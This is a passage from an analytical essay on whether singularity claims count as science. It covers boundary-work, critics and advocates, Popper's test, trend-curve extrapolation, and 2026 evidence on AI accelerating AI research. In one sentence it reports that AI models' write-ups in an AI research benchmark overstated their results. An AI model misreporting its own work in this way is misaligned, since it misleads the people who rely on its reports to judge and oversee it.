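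In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists distinguish science from non-science in practice, which he called "boundary-work". When speaking to the public, scientists pick out some characteristics of science, such as its experiments or its usefulness, and use them to exclude others. They may want to take over another profession's territory, shut out rivals who also claim to be scientists, or protect their own work from outside control.

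John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted science to have more influence and public money. The Church and the engineers both stood in the way, so he criticised both, describing science differently in each case. Against the Church, he presented science as useful and based on observation. After clergymen credited the nation's prayers with the Prince of Wales's recovery from typhoid, Tyndall supported an experiment, never carried out, in which the country would pray for the patients of one hospital and researchers would compare death rates before and after. Against the engineers, he presented science as theory, pursued by people who cared little for practical ends. Gieryn did not accuse him of dishonesty, because science is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall emphasised whichever side suited his argument.

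Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh wanted to keep phrenologists out of science. George Combe and his fellow phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull, and until at least 1820 the leading ones had a popular reputation as scientists. The anatomists objected that the phrenologists had religious ambitions, that their theories were too vague to test, and that they appealed to popular opinion instead of to experts. Combe answered that the experts had already made up their minds, told his audiences to observe nature for themselves, and compared himself with Galileo. When the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments that seemed to contradict one of Combe's claims about the brain, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He lost the dispute, and Edinburgh University denied him a chair. Psychologists later adopted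 some phrenological ideas without admitting phrenologists to their field.

Gieryn's example of scientists resisting outside control is from 1982, when US officials wanted to restrict publications that might help the Soviet military. In its report, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences separated basic university research from its technological uses, so that scientists would not be blamed for leaks. Elsewhere in the report, the panel reminded legislators that technology depends on basic research.

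Boundary-work explains why people draw the line between science and non-science where they do, but it doesn't show that the line is in the wrong place. The Edinburgh anatomists who rejected phrenology had careers to protect, but they were right that the shape of a skull doesn't reveal a person's character. People who argue that singularity claims aren't science may likewise have both something to gain and a sound objection.

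### Attempts to shut the singularity out

In June 2008 the engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity. Its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, referred to the "creed" of the singularitarians and to "singularity dogma". It asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's conclusion that some people then alive would live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." It then gave reasons, including extrapolations that readers had to take on trust, a poor grasp of neuroscience, and predicted dates that conveniently gave the forecasters a chance of living for ever.

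The writer also blamed the press, arguing that editors who would be ashamed to run a credulous story about UFOs ran credulous stories about the singularity because some of its advocates had impressive achievements, usually outside neuroscience and biology. This is boundary-work against a rival who looks like an insider. An inventor with Kurzweil's record could pass for an authority on the brain, and the writer was telling the magazine's readers that he wasn't one.

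But the same writer conceded most of what a cautious advocate would want. The introduction describes the brain as a powerful and very odd computer, and reports that most mathematical philosophers expect a machine to be able to reproduce all its functions, including consciousness. It adds, "It's a matter of time." The writer objected mainly to the predicted dates and to uploading. The magazine invited the economist Robin Hanson, who described a future economy transformed by intelligent machines, and gave Vinge the last word.

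Other scientists took a similar position. Koch and Tononi (2008), two neuroscientists who contributed to the report, expected people to create consciousness artificially "eventually", though perhaps not in the way popular scenarios described. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson allowed that people might have superintelligent AI and eternal life within a century, but thought this less likely than nerds commonly supposed and no excuse for neglecting war and poverty. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another contributor, still held this view in 2017, when he said in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* that machines as intelligent and conscious as people were well over a hundred years off. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) quotes the cognitive scientist as saying that if Kurzweil's ideas came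 to pass it "certainly would spell the end of human life", which is a worry about the singularity's consequences rather than its scientific standing.

John Horgan went further than any of them. In his article for the 2008 report, he told engineers and scientists to work on the world's problems instead of "indulging in escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies". A year later he published an essay called "Science Cult", and Scientific American quotes its warning about "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". Horgan grants that his rivals look scientific but denies that they are, as the Edinburgh anatomists did with Combe.

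Horgan gave his reasons to a wider public in *The Singularity Cult* (2025). He recalled debating Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit in San Jose, where he described himself as the token sceptic. Kurzweil showed slides of accelerating technologies, and Horgan answered with fields that were not accelerating, such as the treatment of cancer and schizophrenia and the study of how brains make minds. This was a fair reply to the claim that everything speeds up together, but it does not answer advocates who expect progress in computing alone to be enough for a singularity.

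By 2025 he no longer found the cult funny. ChatGPT had surprised him, and some of the richest men in the world now held some version of the belief and had influence with President Trump. He still stood by the word "pseudoscientific". Since ChatGPT did not change his mind about the label, the label probably never depended on a prediction about machines. He seems to apply it according to how people speak. He does not object to the physicists Freeman Dyson and David Deutsch, who also speculate about the far future, because they only invite readers to imagine it. He does object to billionaires who want public money for their fantasies. That is a serious political objection, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

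The best of the hostile articles, *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), was written by a philosopher of science for the same special report. Nordmann called the singularity a myth spread by people who rely on sloppy reasoning and naive extrapolation, and asked how its advocates had got away with it. He argued that specialists react with scepticism and even indignation to extraordinary claims in their own discipline. But much modern research needs several disciplines at once, so electronics engineers and physiologists have to take each other's word. They all want the partnership to succeed, and so "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes."

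Nordmann's evidence shows how hard it is to separate singularity claims from science. He ridiculed the extrapolation that people would soon send thoughts to computers faster than they could speak. He found a version of it in a 2002 report from the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce, which suggested that such methods might sometimes replace spoken language. Any criterion that excluded Kurzweil for predictions of this kind would also have excluded part of official American science. By Nordmann's argument, a puzzled reader can't simply ask an expert either, because the singularity claim draws on computing, neuroscience and economics, and nobody specialises in all three.

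Some specialists did speak from within their own fields. A panel on long-term AI futures, set up by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, produced a sceptical interim report in 2009. In 2010 the biologist P. Z. Myers attacked Kurzweil over his claims about the brain. Both criticisms fit Gieryn's account, since AI researchers have reason to avoid the blame for other people's promises, and a biologist may resent an inventor who explains the brain to the public. But the panel and Myers also knew their subjects better than most of the public did, so their doubts deserve more weight than the word "cult". Myers's criticism, however, weakens only forecasts that depend on copying the brain, and Good's argument doesn't depend on that.

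Lay reporters often did not distinguish scientific from unscientific claims about the singularity. Courtney Boyd Myers's Forbes article *Machine Intelligence* (October 2009) covered that year's Singularity Summit in New York. Its list of "well-known tech soothsayers" puts Kurzweil and an anti-ageing campaigner alongside David Chalmers, a professional philosopher who was about to publish the most careful academic treatment of the singularity claim.

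### Attempts to bring it in

Chalmers's 2010 paper replaces a sweeping story about the singularity with numbered premises that a critic can attack one at a time, which Combe's critics said phrenologists had failed to do for their claims about the skull. The premises are that human-level AI will come, that AI beyond any human will soon follow it, and that superintelligence will soon follow that, in each case "absent defeaters". Together they entail that there will be superintelligence, so anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has to say which premise is false. The form also lets a reader roughly estimate the conclusion's probability. For illustration, if human-level AI has a probability of 0.5 by some date, and each of the two later steps has a probability of 0.8 given the step before it, the probability of reaching superintelligence by this route is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.32. A person can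 therefore think each step at least as likely as not and still think the conclusion unlikely.

Building a human-level AI would confirm the premise that there will be one, but the premise is hard to refute because it has no deadline, so the lack of success to date doesn't count against it. Chalmers supplied a deadline by giving odds for the years before 2100, but a forecaster who gives an event a 55 per cent chance loses little credibility if it doesn't happen. The premises about what comes afterwards are refutable in principle, because each is a prediction that something will follow "soon" if a condition is met. If people had human-level machines for decades, with plenty of money and no disaster, and still got nothing more intelligent, the second premise would be false, but nobody can run that test until human-level machines exist.

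All of the tests need a way to measure intelligence across very different minds, which Eden regarded as an open problem. IQ tests reduce human intelligence to one figure and leave out creative, strategic and social talent. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a universal measure, which scores any human, animal or machine by how well it solves problems in a given environment. They weight each problem by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would generate it, which has proved hard or impossible to determine. Eden also noted that people keep moving the standard. Chess and the quiz game *Jeopardy!* once counted as tests of machine intelligence, and then machines won at both. Until sceptics and advocates accept a test in advance, they can always disagree about whether the latest success showed real intelligence.

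Eden had helped organise the other main attempt to bring the claim into academic life. By his account, he and his colleagues found in 2009 that they could not judge criticisms of the singularity because it was unclear what claim the critics were attacking. They held sessions at two European conferences on computing and philosophy, in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010. In 2010 they also invited experts with opposing views to write for a single book. *Singularity Hypotheses* came out in 2013, with a part reserved for critics and a short rebuttal after each essay. The rebuttals include replies by Vinge and Heylighen to the charges of blind faith and borrowed religion.

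The book's rebuttals matter more than its academic publisher. Good also had an academic publisher, but hardly anybody answered him. Merton's organised scepticism requires that somebody answer, and in this book somebody always did. But Eden reported that none of the speakers at his conference sessions argued for ignoring the risks of AI. This is weak evidence of agreement among scientists at large, because people who accept an invitation to discuss the singularity mostly think it worth discussing.

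Eden also complained that critics often attack the plots of films when they think they are attacking a hypothesis. In *The Terminator* a malevolent machine hunts people, and in *The Matrix* machines farm human bodies for electricity, although Eden reckoned that a body yields about as much as a potato. Nearly all careful writers on the singularity reject such stories. They fear that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people, just as hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without wanting to exterminate it. The complaint is fair when applied to much of the press, and Eden admitted that some scientists and philosophers had encouraged the confusion by using films to explain themselves. It does not apply to Nordmann, Koch or Tononi, who criticised the extrapolations and the neuroscience.

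Eden was also doing boundary-work. He separated "scientific hypotheses" from "pulp" singularities, and closed by saying that the subject was too important for "pundits, amateurs, and opinionated philistines" to speculate about, and also too important to leave to academics and experts. Like Tyndall, he wanted either the authority of science or freedom from its gatekeepers, depending on his opponent.

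### Changing the words

Some advocates stopped defending the word "singularity" and adopted other terms. In 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replacing a contested prediction in its name with a subject that people can research. Bostrom's 2014 book was called *Superintelligence*, a term that describes a kind of mind and does not imply a date or a cosmic turning point. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses the plainer phrase "powerful AI", and in 2024 he objected to colleagues who talk like prophets.

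Wording can affect how an audience judges an idea before anyone has argued for it. A post on dw2blog (2008), the blog of the futurist David Wood, covers a talk by Anders Sandberg on copying brains into computers. It includes the remark that the term "whole brain emulation" sounded more like science than science fiction, which might help the field become a genuine academic discipline. Sandberg joked that his plan must be scientific because it was full of arrows. When Wood's group Transpolitica planned a new project for 2020, it moved the word "transhumanist" into the background because it provoked hostile reactions.

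Wood also asked what advocates do to deserve the hostility. In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity* he lists seven habits that he calls the "Singularity Shadow": naming a date as though it were certain, treating the outcome as certain, exaggerating, dismissing risks, giving the word too many meanings, opposing all regulation on principle, and becoming preoccupied with the singularity. Kurzweil's fixed date and confidence about the outcome illustrate the first two. Wood argued that critics are wrong to treat these faults as a refutation, because the case for taking the singularity seriously does not depend on them. He is right, but a lay reader who has to trust somebody's judgement about a date can reasonably count such habits against the person who gave it.

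His explanation of the critics' motives is much weaker, because he offered no evidence about particular critics. He wrote that some of them fear human extinction, or cling to the hope that the mind is too special for a machine to match, and so welcome any argument that lets them change the subject. IEEE Spectrum's writer had already accused the advocates of a fixation on avoiding death. Each side has therefore said that the other cannot face mortality, but neither accusation helps predict what machines will do.

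Advocates had adopted the word "superintelligence" for its precision, which it then lost. President Trump's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing statute. That statute covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which would seem to include spam filters.

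According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order changes no statute, places no duty on private companies and carries no penalty, although Trump later wrote that the White House considers anyone who keeps the old term "THE ENEMY". He also gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a new legal definition for Congress to consider. Hindustan Times reported that the aim was to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

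Two months later, usage was inconsistent. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the State Department's page about its Pax Silica programme, and the governor of California had ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Congressman Ted Lieu said that Congress would reserve "SI" for language models that had reached, or nearly reached, real superintelligence. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, which by the order's definition would outlaw nearly everything the government now calls SI. This usage also makes the conclusion of Chalmers's argument trivial, because it became true on 29 September 2026 without any machine becoming more intelligent. A reader who sees the word in an official document has to ask whether it refers to a mind far beyond the best human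 ones or to ordinary software.

### Popper's test: prediction or prophecy

Popper distinguished scientific predictions, which are conditional, from prophecies, which announce unconditionally where history is going. An engineer who says that a bridge will fail if a lorry above a certain weight crosses it is making a prediction, while someone who says that the age of bridges is ending is making a prophecy. The same singularity advocate can make both kinds of statement.

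Good's central claim is that if somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine, an intelligence explosion will follow. Such a machine would refute the claim if it had every opportunity to improve on its own design and could not. Good also guessed that the machine would probably arrive before 2000, but the failure of that forecast does not refute his conditional claim.

Vinge mixed conditional prediction with prophecy. In *What is the Singularity?*, part of his 1993 essay, he wrote that if people can create human-level intelligence in a machine, they can almost certainly build something more intelligent soon afterwards. He gave a range of years and described how the world would look if he was wrong. His view that competition would defeat any attempt at a ban is closest to prophecy, because he made his forecast conditional on what machines can do but not on what people might decide.

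Kurzweil fits Popper's description of a prophet best. His Law of Accelerating Returns is a claim about the direction of all history, and he derives the singularity from it unconditionally. In public he sometimes adds conditions. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critic's chapter, quotes him saying at the 2024 South by Southwest festival that by 2029 "diligent" people would gain back a year of life expectancy for every year they lived. Asked whether anyone in the audience would live to be five hundred, he answered "Absolutely", provided they were still alive in five years. *Machines of Loving Grace* shows that these conditions do little to limit his claims. They concern the listener's habits and luck, and don't specify what medicine would have to achieve or what result would prove him wrong. His bet on the Turing test differs from these predictions because he can lose it.

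Some sceptics use a quicker test, based on the predicted date. *In the Year 9595*, published in Scientific American, expresses suspicion of any "soothsayer" who places the greatest event in history within his own lifetime, and a wish that somebody would for once name the year 7510. Kurzweil, who was 77 in 2025, would be 97 in 2045, when he expects the singularity. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is about the forecaster's wishes, and it would also dismiss anyone who correctly predicted that something would happen soon.

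Chalmers did the most to meet Popper's standard of falsifiability, because he stated his conditions and gave odds. But he also added the qualification "absent defeaters". If the century ends without human-level AI, a stubborn believer could blame some defeater, just as Combe blamed the inexactness of his science when Hamilton's results went against him. Chalmers limited this risk by naming the defeaters beforehand. On his terms, a believer may cite a war or a ban, but may not argue that the problem was harder than expected.

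### Walsh's test: who fills the prophet's role

Popper's distinction makes "prophet" a term of reproach, but Lynda Walsh argues in *Scientists as Prophets* (2013) that scientists who advise the public already fill a prophet's role. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who opposed religious authority over nature, praised the "prophets, priests and kings of science" in an 1866 lecture. When an epidemiologist tells a minister how many people will fall ill next winter, the minister can't see that future and has to decide how far to trust her.

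If Walsh is right, behaving like a prophet does not count against Kurzweil. He fills the role more fully than the others, since he tours, lectures and answers questions about how long his listeners will live. Unlike him, an epidemiologist advising a minister can usually point to past epidemics and to colleagues who will check her figures first. Vinge took the role for an afternoon, at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, when he told his audience to watch for signs of the singularity. Good and Chalmers wrote mainly for other specialists and hardly filled the role, although Good's opening sentence about human survival sounds like a sermon.

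Walsh's argument is most awkward for the advocates who have tried hardest to sound like scientists. Amodei can refuse to talk like a prophet, but when the head of an AI company describes what powerful AI will do, the governments and newspapers listening to him cannot check his claims for themselves.

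## Whether trends can be projected to a singularity

Kurzweil takes his dates for the singularity from charts that show technical progress accelerating. Governments and newspapers can check this reasoning, though they cannot check what the head of an AI company knows. Critics distrust the method more than any other part of the case for a singularity. Some object that several different curves fit the same past data but lead to different futures. Others say the points on the chart depend on what someone chose to count.

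### Kurzweil's law

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that an evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the methods it has already produced to develop the next ones. He counted technology as such a process, since engineers use existing computers to design new ones. He added that better results attract more money, which speeds up progress further.

He turned this into a small model of computing. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dW/dt = kW, where k is a constant, so knowledge grows exponentially. He then added that people spend exponentially more on computing, which makes k itself grow. The result is a double exponential, a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking.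 (The solution he printed is wrong, because its exponent grows only with the square of time, but the curve he fitted to his data is a true double exponential.)

The model assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. If discoveries become harder once the easy ones are gone, growth will be slower than the equations predict.

Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number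 of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

He then moved from the price of computing to progress in general, estimating that its rate doubles every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. A first decade at twice that rate counts as 20 years, a second at four times the rate counts as 40, and ten such decades add up to 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. The unit is doubtful, because nobody knows how to measure a year of progress the way engineers can measure calculations per second.

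Even the computing curve has fallen below its formula, which gives about 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 in 2023. According to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, Kurzweil's later data fell short of that by a factor of about a hundred. Computing still became far cheaper, but not at the ever-increasing rate that a double exponential requires.

### Three curves that start alike

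People in this debate often say "exponential" when they mean one of two other curves. An exponential, x = a·e^(rt), where a is the starting value and r the growth rate, grows by the same percentage every year and is finite at every date. One commenter on *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson's review of Kurzweil's book, complained that an exponential takes infinitely long to reach infinity, so it cannot produce a singularity. Kurzweil had already said that growth would stay finite and would look like a rupture only to people with today's minds.

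A hyperbola, x = C/(T−t), becomes infinite at date T. Solomonoff's speed explosion follows this curve, on which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If C is 40 and T is 2045, the value is 1 in 2005, 2 in 2025, 4 in 2035 and 8 in 2040. Nothing physical can be infinite, so a real trend that follows a hyperbola must leave it before T, and the curve cannot be used to predict what happens then. Projections of this kind are older than computers. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output, and that he later predicted progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

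A logistic curve, or S-curve, has the formula x = M/(1 + e^(−r(t−t₀))), where M is a ceiling and t₀ is the date when x reaches half of M. Its growth rate is r(1 − x/M), so at a tenth of the ceiling the curve is still growing at 90 percent of the exponential rate. The table compares an exponential with a logistic that has a ceiling of 100, both with r at 10 percent a year.

| Years from the logistic's midpoint | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic's yearly growth |
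|---|---|---|---|
| 50 before | 0.67 | 0.67 | 9.9% |
| 30 before | 5.0 | 4.7 | 9.5% |
| 22 before | 11.1 | 10.0 | 9.0% |
| 10 before | 36.8 | 26.9 | 7.3% |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 20 after | 739 | 88 | 1.2% |

In the first 28 years the table covers, the two curves are never more than about 11 percent apart, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. Early data also do not reveal how high the ceiling is. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 would fit the same early figures and would have reached 99 when the exponential reached 100.

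Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant who reviewed Kurzweil's book for an academic journal, argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that all natural growth follows S-curves, which look exponential at first but later level off. Total American oil production, for instance, closely followed an exponential curve from 1859 to 1951, then fell below it after reaching about a fifth of its eventual ceiling.

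Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new technology takes over when the old one flattens, so the whole series keeps rising exponentially. Modis answers that the series must eventually flatten too. Kurzweil agrees but expects this to happen only after the singularity. They therefore disagree about how high the ceiling is, which no one can determine from the curve so far.

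Modis tried to settle the matter with a rule of thumb. He held that no growth process can seriously affect society before it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, so trends that already matter can grow only about tenfold more. He defended the rule partly by comparison with tree seedlings, which rabbits can eat until they reach about a tenth of full height. But a seedling's chances of survival do not show that a technology must reach a tenth of its ceiling before it can change society. Guessing a ceiling is also risky. Fisher and Severini note that Modis expected American internet use to level off at about 72 percent of the population, and that it is now about 92 percent.

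### Milestones and the people who choose them

A chart near the beginning of *The Singularity Is Near* shows major turning points coming closer together toward the present. It uses data that Modis collected, and the best reason to distrust the data is his own account of how he compiled them. He took 302 events, from the Big Bang to the internet, out of fifteen timelines and grouped them into 28 clusters. He says that one timeline consisted of his own guesses, that another came without dates, so he supplied them, and that one source was an assignment a biology professor had posted online.

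Modis then defined a milestone's importance as the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next one, and treated all the milestones as equally important. The change each one brought is therefore a constant divided by the gap that follows it. Electricity, cars and aeroplanes form a cluster a hundred years before 2000, the transistor and DNA a cluster fifty years before, and the internet and the human genome a cluster five years before, so the gaps are 50 and 45 years. The method assigns more change to the transistor and DNA than to electricity, cars and aeroplanes only because the gap that follows is five years shorter.

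Modis also suspected that the crowding of events toward the present might be an illusion, because people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. If a historian remembers one great event from 1,600 years ago, one from 800 years ago, one from 400 years ago, and so on, the gaps between them halve each time, and a chart of them will point to a singularity in whatever year it is drawn.

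Modis nevertheless used the data to compare two forecasts. An exponential fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and infinite change shortly after that. A logistic fit put the next two in 2033 and 2078. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reported that the milestones the exponential predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had not occurred. This is weaker evidence against the exponential than it appears, because an advocate could nominate the deep learning breakthroughs of the 2010s, and under Modis's definition nobody can calculate a milestone's importance until the next one arrives.

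His exponential fit reached infinity in a finite time because it was exponential in the number of milestones, not in years. Each gap between milestones was about half as long as the one before, so an infinite number of them would fit into a finite period, as in hyperbolic growth.

In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess took Kurzweil's claim that people would repeat the whole technical achievement of the twentieth century in about fourteen years, and then again in seven, and kept halving. After fifteen rounds, some 27 years on, a century's worth of change would take about eight hours, which he found absurd. The result is absurd, but Kurzweil's stated rule doesn't require it. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the steps take about 12.5 years, 6.6 years, 4.5 years and so on, and the fifteenth takes nearly a year. By halving every step, Bess had assumed hyperbolic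 growth instead of exponential growth. Kurzweil invited the mistake by quoting only the first two steps, which look like halving, and by adding elsewhere that the acceleration itself accelerates.

Aaronson told the commenter on his review that a literal singularity might follow if the time each burst of growth takes were itself shrinking exponentially. It would follow if the doubling time halved with every doubling, because growth would then be hyperbolic and become infinite on a fixed date. If the doubling time instead halved every ten years, growth would be double exponential and would stay finite at every date.

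Bess also compared the singularity to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows exponentially and always stops, either because it uses up its fuel or because it blows the fuel apart. But a chain reaction that stops can still destroy a city, so a limit on growth is reassuring only if the limit is low. His better argument was that history has no fixed destination. Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to nuclear war in 1962, and such a war would have ended Kurzweil's trends whatever curve they had been following.

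### The complexity brake

In a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves asked what people would have to achieve before 2045, rather than dispute the curves. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that to get the software people must understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They expected none of these by 2045. They doubted that people would understand the brain by then because of what they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their explanation that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more.

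Within days, Kurzweil complained in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) that Allen did not seem to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, which Kurzweil had written to answer such objections, including the claims that software is "stuck in the mud" and that the brain is too complicated. His 2001 essay had already granted that hardware was not enough and proposed to get the software by copying the brain, one thin slice at a time, with scanners whose resolution was improving exponentially. This doesn't fully answer Allen's objection, because a perfect map of the neurons would not show which details matter.

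Recent progress in AI fits Kurzweil's conclusion better than his reasoning. The language models that now write programs and prove theorems came from something closer to the third route. Engineers trained them on enormous amounts of text and code, without first having to understand or copy a brain. The complexity brake may still be real in neuroscience, but it has not slowed AI as Allen and Greaves expected.

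In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson based similar doubts on how research works. He wrote that theorists learn to approach a question like "How can we build a human-level AI?" by looking for an easier one they would have to answer first. They also learn not to say how long the original will take. If forced to guess, he would say many more centuries or even millennia.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. When heavier-than-air flight was five years off, he wrote, it still looked fifty years off or impossible. The progress of the 2020s has made Aaronson's guess look much too long. But Yudkowsky's point also counts against advocates who predict dates, as he acknowledged when he remarked that Moore's law was no use for timing AI.

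### Disagreements that no chart settles

Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think most of the disagreement isn't technical. They divide the participants into sceptics and "transformationalists", who largely assume that AI could soon match human intelligence and transform society. They trace the division to three questions. The first is whether intelligence is possible without a living body, and whether people would recognise it. The second is how long a period forecasters may consider, since Kurzweil begins with the Big Bang while the economist Daron Acemoglu will not look more than ten years ahead. The third is whether innovation will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate. They hold that science cannot prove any of the answers, and that a confident transformationalist needs favourable answers to all three.

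They apply the same criticism to Modis. He and Kurzweil argue over which curve to fit, but both assume that one curve can describe rabbits, oil wells, computers and the history of the universe.

Evidence can help answer the third question more than Fisher and Severini suggest. They cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, may be halving about every 13 years. At that rate, a field would need eight times as much effort after 39 years to keep growing at the same pace. This finding contradicts the assumption in Kurzweil's model that computing always adds knowledge at the same rate. But it does not rule out acceleration, because machines that could do research might increase the effort faster than the problems get harder.

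Their most original criticism concerns surveys of experts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on polls of AI researchers instead of the extrapolations of Vinge and Kurzweil, and concluded that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, and that only 31 percent of the people invited to the more recent survey answered. They argue that many of these respondents had probably already absorbed ideas about the singularity. If so, the polls would have repeated the old extrapolations while giving them "an air of scientific credibility".

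The sampling problem is real, and the pollsters had admitted part of it. The rest of the criticism is conjecture, since nobody asked the respondents where their dates came from, and some may have relied on their own laboratory work. Even so, a lay reader should not count such a survey as independent support for Kurzweil's curve.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), are more specific about what would slow change. By "normal" they mean comparable with electricity or the internet, so they expect large changes over decades. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the time that people and institutions take to adopt those products. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to reorganise their buildings and their work. On this view,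 AI capabilities could rise steeply while most people's lives change gradually.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied that people were already adopting AI quickly and often did not wait for their institutions. A reply that matters more to the singularity is that a hospital may take years to trust a new system, but a company that uses AI to improve AI does not have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence is therefore least relevant to Good's idea of machines that design better machines, and evidence about that idea has to come from the AI laboratories.

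### Whether AI now speeds up its own development

AI companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps to build its successors, and in 2026 several groups tried to measure it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant speed-up. According to a Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to work on about 88 percent of the changes. The share that AI agents handled entirely rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September.

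The company also combined 92 tests into an index to track how fast its Gemini models were improving. The index rose by 0.091 points a month until 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards, about 30 percent faster. The difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. However, a modest speed-up would be hard to detect in so few months, so the result does not rule one out. The newest model, Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to greater investment and computing power.

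Six weeks later the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement explained the faster pace of the laboratory's recent models. Google had released further models since the October report, so both statements may be true. But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he did not say how large the effect was, and until he does, the published index deserves more weight than his claim.

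One of Google's own examples shows that a real feedback loop in AI development can be small. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that Google's AlphaEvolve system improved an operation used in training Gemini by 23 percent, which shortened the training run by about 1 percent. This implies that the operation took up only about a twentieth of the training time. AI can speed up one step a great deal without speeding up the whole process much, because the other steps take as long as before.

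Two tests of AI research skill from October 2026 seem to conflict. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by the research group Epoch AI, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated the results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn gave a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, eight open-ended AI research tasks. It chose experiments for a fixed coding agent to run and drew the conclusions. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task.

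Opus 5.5 was newer, and the tests measured different abilities. One required choosing good experiments on a set problem, and the other required thinking of a method nobody had suggested. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that efficiency on their tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025. That trend covers little more than three doublings, and a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, can double three times before it reaches a tenth of its ceiling.

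In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capability. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. If progress depends mainly on ideas, AI that finds ideas could accelerate it without much larger training runs. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips could still limit this acceleration. He did not measure how many of the better algorithms AI had discovered.

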